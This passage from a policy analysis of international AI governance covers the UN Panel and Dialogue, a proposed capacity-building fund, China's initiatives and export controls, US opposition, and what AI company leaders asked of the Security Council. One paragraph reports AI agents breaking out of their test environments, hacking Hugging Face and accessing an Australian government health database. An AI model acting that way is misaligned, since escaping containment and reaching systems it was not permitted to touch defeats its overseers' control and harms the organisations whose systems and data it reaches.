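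The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, have the harder task of consulting governments and trying to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. The results will feed into a review of the Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when governments may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. The NYU Center on International Cooperation argues that the months before May will determine whether broad participation can produce any common political understanding. If it does, governments will have agreed on wording that they could later put into a treaty or a national law, but they will still have no vote on AI training runs.

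### What became of the global fund?

The Advisory Body estimated that capacity-building would need $350 million to $1 billion a year, including contributions in kind. In the Compact, governments asked only for "innovative voluntary financing options" that took the idea of a fund into account, as the United Nations' *Objective 5.9* page shows. Guterres responded in July 2025 by proposing a fund that would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and spend it over two to four years. The annual amount would roughly match the Advisory Body's estimate.

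The UN Secretary-General's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) proposes a fund and sorts countries into five tiers, from those with almost no AI capacity (tier 0) to those that develop leading models (tier 4). The fund would mainly help countries move from tier 0 to tier 1, where they would have a basic computing facility, some trained people and a national AI strategy. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no such strategy. Guterres describes tier 1 countries as able to take part effectively in international discussions about governing AI, so the fund would give countries more influence in those discussions, but not a vote.

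Recipients would have some say over the fund itself, because their representatives would sit on its steering committee with donors and UN agencies. Independent experts would assess the projects. But all contributions would be voluntary, so a donor who disliked the committee's choices could stop paying.

Raising the money is the bigger problem. Guterres has suggested, among other options, that large technology platforms donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. At the higher rate, raising $1 billion would require donations on $2 trillion of transactions. The Advisory Body found that private companies had given an existing UN development fund only $83,155 in total since 2017. Guterres was still appealing for the money at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, saying, "Our target is $3 billion" (UN Geneva, 2026). The fund was still a proposal when the Congolese prime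 minister endorsed it that September.

### Does China offer a larger share?

China made its main statement of principles before the Advisory Body started work. In the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which Xi Jinping announced that October, the Chinese government said that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, and the use of technological monopolies or unilateral coercion to disrupt supply chains. It also called for a stronger voice for developing countries, and supported discussions within the UN about an international institution to govern AI.

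The complaint about coercion fits American controls on chip exports, although the text does not name the United States. Like India's position at the UN, an equal right to develop AI is a claim to decide about AI within a country's own borders. It gives Barbados no influence over the models that Chinese companies train, and China could use it to argue against foreign limits on those models. The UN institution could give other countries some influence, but China commits to very little by supporting discussions about it.

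China has since begun building its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Its headquarters will probably be there too. Participants in the Brookings discussion noted that large emerging economies dominated the high-level signatories, that no Western country had joined, and that few African countries had. Africa's low participation matters because the earlier AI initiatives also left out Africa more than any other region.

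Chinese officials describe the organisation as a platform for cooperation on innovation. If that description is accurate, even an equal vote for each member would apply only to the organisation's own programmes. It would not let a country such as Pakistan or Brazil question a training run at a Chinese company such as Moonshot.

China's supporters can point to a more practical contribution in the capable downloadable models that Chinese companies have published. Participants in the Brookings discussion thought that China had done more to build capacity this way than through diplomatic commitments. They described the organisation as more of an exercise in optics. They spoke anonymously at an American think tank, so their view of Chinese motives deserves some caution, but their observation that the organisation offers no clear commitments does not depend on motives.

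Wider participation and Chinese influence are compatible. A government may offer other countries useful technology because it hopes they will depend on it or support it at the UN, and those countries may still be better off. A better test of the offer is whether China accepts limits on its freedom to withhold the technology.

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne explained in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not accessing them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt. The commerce ministry says that most AI technology will stay freely exportable and that one aim is to prevent misuse.

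These rules would be much milder than the American order of June 2026, but they would still give Beijing control over something many developing countries want. A hospital in Lagos could keep using a restricted Chinese model over the internet, but running that model on Nigerian machines, where no foreign company could switch it off, might require Beijing's approval. That is hard to reconcile with equal rights to develop AI. The controls would be easier to defend as a safety measure if China published clear criteria and let partner countries challenge refusals, rather than leaving officials to decide case by case, which would turn licences into favours.

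### The call by Finland and Norway

Finland and Norway, rather than the UN or China, made the proposal that bears most directly on AI companies' decisions. On 21 September 2026 they launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. They want developers to test models before deployment, independent evaluators to examine them, and countries to adopt common standards. Jahangir and Hendrix report that, by the Norwegian government's count, 22 leaders backed the call at its launch.

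The call also asks governments to explore an international institution. This goes further than the Advisory Body was willing to go in 2024, but governments would still be far from designing one. The important choices would be whether the institution could make a company wait for test results, whether it could block a release after a bad result, and who would appoint the testers. If it could both delay and block releases, it would have something close to a veto, which countries with a vote in it would share. If it could only publish its findings, it would be much like the Panel, but with better access to the models.

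American and Chinese companies would have to submit their models, and only their own governments could readily force them to. The signatories could also keep untested models out of their own markets, as countries do with aircraft that fail safety standards. A company would lose customers that way, but it could still build the model and sell it elsewhere.

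## Why does the United States refuse, and what do AI companies offer?

Most of the world's large-scale AI computing power is in the United States, so any limit on frontier training would need American cooperation. The US government used to sponsor UN work on AI but now opposes even the UN's scientific panel. Meanwhile, the heads of two leading American AI companies are asking the UN for common rules.

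### The vote on the Panel

In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint 40 experts to the Panel, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The United States insisted on the recorded vote, and only Paraguay joined it in voting against. At the same meeting, the Assembly filled two seats on a UN inspection body without a vote, one of them with an American. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained on the Panel appointments, and the other 72 members cast no vote. Ukraine said it supported the Panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

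The American representative objected "with sovereignty in mind" and called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". In the American view, the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition in this century.

The Panel cannot regulate anything, so the objection makes more sense as a worry about what the Panel might lead to. The United States could protect itself from binding rules by refusing to join a treaty or vetoing a Security Council order, but it cannot stop other governments from acting on the Panel's findings. If the Panel reported that a certain kind of model was dangerous and 40 countries then barred such models from their markets, American companies would lose sales even though the United States had not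 agreed to anything.

Spain's representative replied most directly on sovereignty, saying that AI creates an interdependence that calls for "governance frameworks that no State can build by itself". Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the vote and repeated the group's demand for fair inclusion. Uruguay could also have argued from sovereignty that its people may object to what Californian models do in their country, just as Americans may object to foreigners influencing what happens in California.

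### From sponsor to opponent

Two years earlier, in March 2024, the United States had sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. That December, Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired a Security Council meeting on AI, which the United Nations called a "signature event" of the US presidency of the Council. In *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, Britain's deputy ambassador, James Kariuki, thanked the United States for its leadership on AI governance.

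China sponsored its own resolution in 2024, and China and the United States supported each other's. According to Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, China wanted the UN, where states decide, to have a "central and coordinating role", while the United States relied more on companies, researchers and civil society. The United States also announced a $100 million programme to widen access to AI, with $30 million in foreign aid and the rest in funding or credits from AI companies. The money would have helped countries use AI, but would not have given them a say in decisions about building it.

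The Trump administration did not force a vote in August 2025, when the Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue by consensus. A month later Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* notes that he spoke the day before the UN launched the Dialogue.

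According to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*, the United States argued that broad overregulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation, and makes it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". In its statement, the United States also counted "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations that it said endanger progress.

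The point about centralisation has some merit, because costly rules favour companies large enough to comply with them, and a few governments could capture a global regulator. But other speakers in the same debate complained about centralisation that already exists. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, wanted a global framework to limit the harm from "a few countries and private companies wielding such immense power". His Algerian counterpart, Ahmed Attaf, said Africa has 18% of the world's people but 1% of the world's capacity to store and process data.

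On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he also compared people who warn that AI could kill everyone to those who had warned about global warming. He said that America was far ahead of China and would stay there.

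The argument from competition depends on whom a limit would bind. A limit on American companies alone would help China catch up. A limit that also bound Chinese companies would leave the gap roughly unchanged, which should suit the United States because it is ahead. Washington would need a way to check China's compliance, which is hard. That difficulty is a reason to work on verification, but in its statements at the UN the United States uses it to justify not negotiating at all.

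The administration rejects a process that includes every government and might one day constrain American companies. It does not object to government power over AI as such. In a post that same month, Trump called the existential threat a "hoax" but also said his administration had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. It had used such power in June, when it ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from two models. The administration also does not refuse every international agreement. The Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents.

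The United States still attends the UN's meetings. The White House sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in its science office, to the Dialogue in July 2026, where she spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. Many other governments sent ministers, but Brookings describes American participation as "working level". An official at that level can follow the discussion and object to wording without suggesting that Washington accepts the forum's authority.

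### What does Washington offer instead?

The main alternative is Pax Silica, a partnership to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. Ten more partners, including Argentina, Chile, Germany and the European Union, joined at a second summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. The United States and 34 other nations also signed a joint statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

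Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who presented the statement, told governments not to try to control every layer of the technology at home. He offered them "innovation sovereignty", which he defined as "the ability to contribute to tomorrow's breakthroughs", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). By that definition, a country without much computing power has little sovereignty. Helberg's advice makes economic sense, since few countries could build an entire chip industry. But countries that follow it would depend on partners who may cut them off.

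Participants in the Brookings discussion said many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance that they would still have access to American frontier models after the June hold. They would have had less need to ask if Pax Silica had given them a vote on access, or even a binding promise. Several participants also questioned what the initiative had to offer, because it had no public framework or roadmap.

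The United States does offer some money. In July the State Department invited bids for three cooperative agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million, to build a platform that would speed up shipments of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals. The pilot would be with Panama's ports and customs authorities. Panama may well benefit, but faster customs clearance doesn't affect who decides when a model is safe to release.

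Governments can join Pax Silica and still work through the UN. El Salvador joined in June and co-chaired the Dialogue in July. Costa Rica, which had helped Spain steer the resolution that created the Panel, also joined. Panama's foreign minister had urgently called for international AI rules in September 2025. These governments apparently want both American technology and a universal forum, and so far Washington has not made them choose.

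### Would a network work better than a central body?

One can oppose a global AI regulator without sharing Trump's view of the UN. Kerry and colleagues, writing for Brookings, argue that it is too early to consolidate AI governance. They would rather expand the existing mix of government groups, standards bodies, safety institutes and expert networks. They argue that no single body knows enough to govern a technology that changes this fast. If one forum in a network stalls, others can carry on, and governments can compare several approaches before committing to any. Small groups of like-minded countries can also agree on more than the whole UN can.

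Their best example began in 2023, when the G7 produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD then built a system for companies to report how they apply it. By early 2025, a group of 56 governments, including the G7's own, supported the process. That is faster than the UN has managed. But the code is voluntary, and the G7 leaders' texts from their June 2026 summit did not mention the process, so governments in a network can also lose interest.

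AI companies have an interest in avoiding a strong central regulator, and some of them fund the institutions behind this argument. In its 2026 commentary on the summits, Brookings lists Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft as donors. The 2025 paper names Meta and Microsoft as donors to Brookings, and Facebook, Google and Microsoft as donor members of its partner institute in Brussels. Both publications say donations did not influence their findings. The funding is a reason to check the argument carefully, but does not make it wrong.

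The Advisory Body had already accepted much of it. These UN experts recommended a network of small bodies with no central regulator, so "centralized control" describes their proposal poorly. The main disagreement is about who joins the network and when. Kerry and colleagues think it logical for the G7 to start, because its members develop and deploy AI fastest, and want to bring in other countries later. The Advisory Body could accept such groups early on, but also wanted a forum open to every country.

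Networks are also weak at enforcing limits. Kerry and colleagues compare AI governance to the internet, where information can take another path if one is blocked. That flexibility helps with sharing research and spreading standards, but it would also let a company avoid a rule against a dangerous training run by training elsewhere. They acknowledge that companies can exploit differences between national rules, and want governments to align them. That may be enough for most AI policy, but a limit on frontier training would have to cover every country likely to host it.

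### What did the companies ask the Security Council for?

On 23 September 2026, the day after Trump's speech, France convened the Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". Amodei said that managing the risks was "ultimately bigger than any one company". ABC News reported both quotations in *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

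Their requests were more modest than these statements might suggest. The table draws mostly on Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), but the call for licensing is from Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI.

| Speaker | Main requests | What other countries would gain |
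|---|---|---|
| Altman (OpenAI) | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks; fast incident reporting; secure channels for sharing threats | Information, and perhaps a voice in writing the standards |
| Amodei (Anthropic) | A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; common tests; ways for states to assess models and verify commitments; notice of serious incidents | Information, and a means of checking what companies tell them |
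| Delangue (Hugging Face) | Mandatory sharing of full records of what AI agents do; more open-source AI | Information, and models they can run themselves |
| Bengio (the Panel) | Licensing of frontier AI; a common definition of incidents and a shared way to report them | Possibly a veto, depending on who issues the licences |

In these accounts, neither Altman nor Amodei offered foreign governments a vote or a veto over training or release. Altman wanted democratic processes and "governments accountable to the people they serve" to shape the decisions, and said this would require international cooperation. A law passed by Congress would satisfy the call for democratic processes, and international cooperation could mean anything from informal talks to a treaty.

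In May 2023, Altman and two other founders of OpenAI called for a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency to regulate the most advanced AI. Its inspectors would have had far more power than a reporting system has. Altman may still want such an agency, but the press accounts of his 2026 speech do not mention one.

Amodei does accept that someone other than the company should be able to stop a release. In a June 2026 essay, he proposed mandatory testing by third parties. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models* quotes him as saying that if a model presented unacceptable risks, "the government should have the power to block or deter deployment". He appears to intend this veto for the American government. His proposal on verification is the most useful one for other countries, because it would let a foreign ministry check what a model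 can do instead of taking Anthropic's word for it, though the ministry still couldn't stop the release.

Governments have an immediate use for incident reporting, even though it would give them less power than a veto. In July, AI agents that OpenAI had built broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. A duty to notify the affected countries would slightly limit the companies' discretion, because they could no longer decide whom to tell and when.

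The governments in the room responded differently. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with the executives that the world could not leave it to them to prevent disaster, and promised to seek a single set of global standards through the G20, which Britain leads in 2027. Kratsios said that worries about control were no reason to pause development or create a "new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against technological cliques and promoted open-source models.

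China is less hostile than the United States to oversight within the UN, as The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) observes. But neither country backed the call for binding safety measures that more than 20 mostly European leaders issued before the Assembly. France also invited the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot to make statements, but Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention either company. American executives did say publicly which rules they would accept.

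### Do the companies act on what they say?

Altman and Amodei told the Council that they would slow down if they saw a threat. ABC News noted that both companies had released new models in the week or so since their first calls to "pace the frontier". A company can release a model it considers safe while worrying about the next one, so these releases do not prove bad faith. Altman said that OpenAI had slowed down on its own in the past and would do so again, and in late November Amodei announced a delay in training Anthropic's next model. But even if the companies are sincere, they still decide what is safe and when to slow down, and nobody else has a say.

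When the companies have asked for binding action, they have mostly asked Washington. In March 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic sent the White House proposals for its AI action plan. OpenAI wanted federal protection from state AI laws and a voluntary partnership between companies and the government. Anthropic wanted the government to test models for national security risks and tighten export controls on chips. Tighter export controls would give the United States more power over who gets advanced AI, and OpenAI's proposal would have left fewer public bodies able to constrain the company, though neither request amounts to opposition to the UN.

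Anthropic also welcomed commitments by more than 16 companies, ahead of the Paris summit in February 2025, to follow safety and security plans. Outsiders can use these plans to hold a company to account, but each company writes its own plan and can change it without consulting countries such as Barbados.

The evidence shows that AI companies support common standards and incident reporting, and that Anthropic also supports letting a government block a release. It does not show Altman or Amodei supporting or openly resisting a vote for foreign governments. They have good reason to avoid the question, since clearly endorsing such a vote would anger Washington and clearly rejecting it would be hard to reconcile with what they told the Council.

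Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the fears behind Amodei's proposed slowdown overblown. Rejecting the case for restraint is different from opposing a role for the UN, and Huang sits on the UN-backed AI for Good Global Commission. A chip company can easily support bringing billions more people online, because those people are future customers.

Delangue objects to the concentration of AI itself. According to Xinhua, he told the Council that the biggest risk was unequal access to powerful AI, which could favour attackers over defenders, and a few companies and countries over everyone else. His remedy is openness, which also suits Hugging Face's business. A ministry in Dakar could inspect and adapt an open model, and keep using it whatever the US government ordered, but this would not give the ministry influence over what OpenAI trains next.

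AI companies have ample access to international discussions about AI. James Manyika of Google co-chaired the UN's Advisory Body, whose members included Natasha Crampton of Microsoft and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. Manyika now also sits on the AI for Good Global Commission with Huang, Amazon's Andy Jassy and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Expert bodies need people who know how companies build these systems, and the Advisory Body's recommendations did little to favor industry. Still, when G7 leaders met in France in June 2026, executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others joined them for a working lunch on regulation and infrastructure. Kenya and Egypt were the only African countries France invited as partners.
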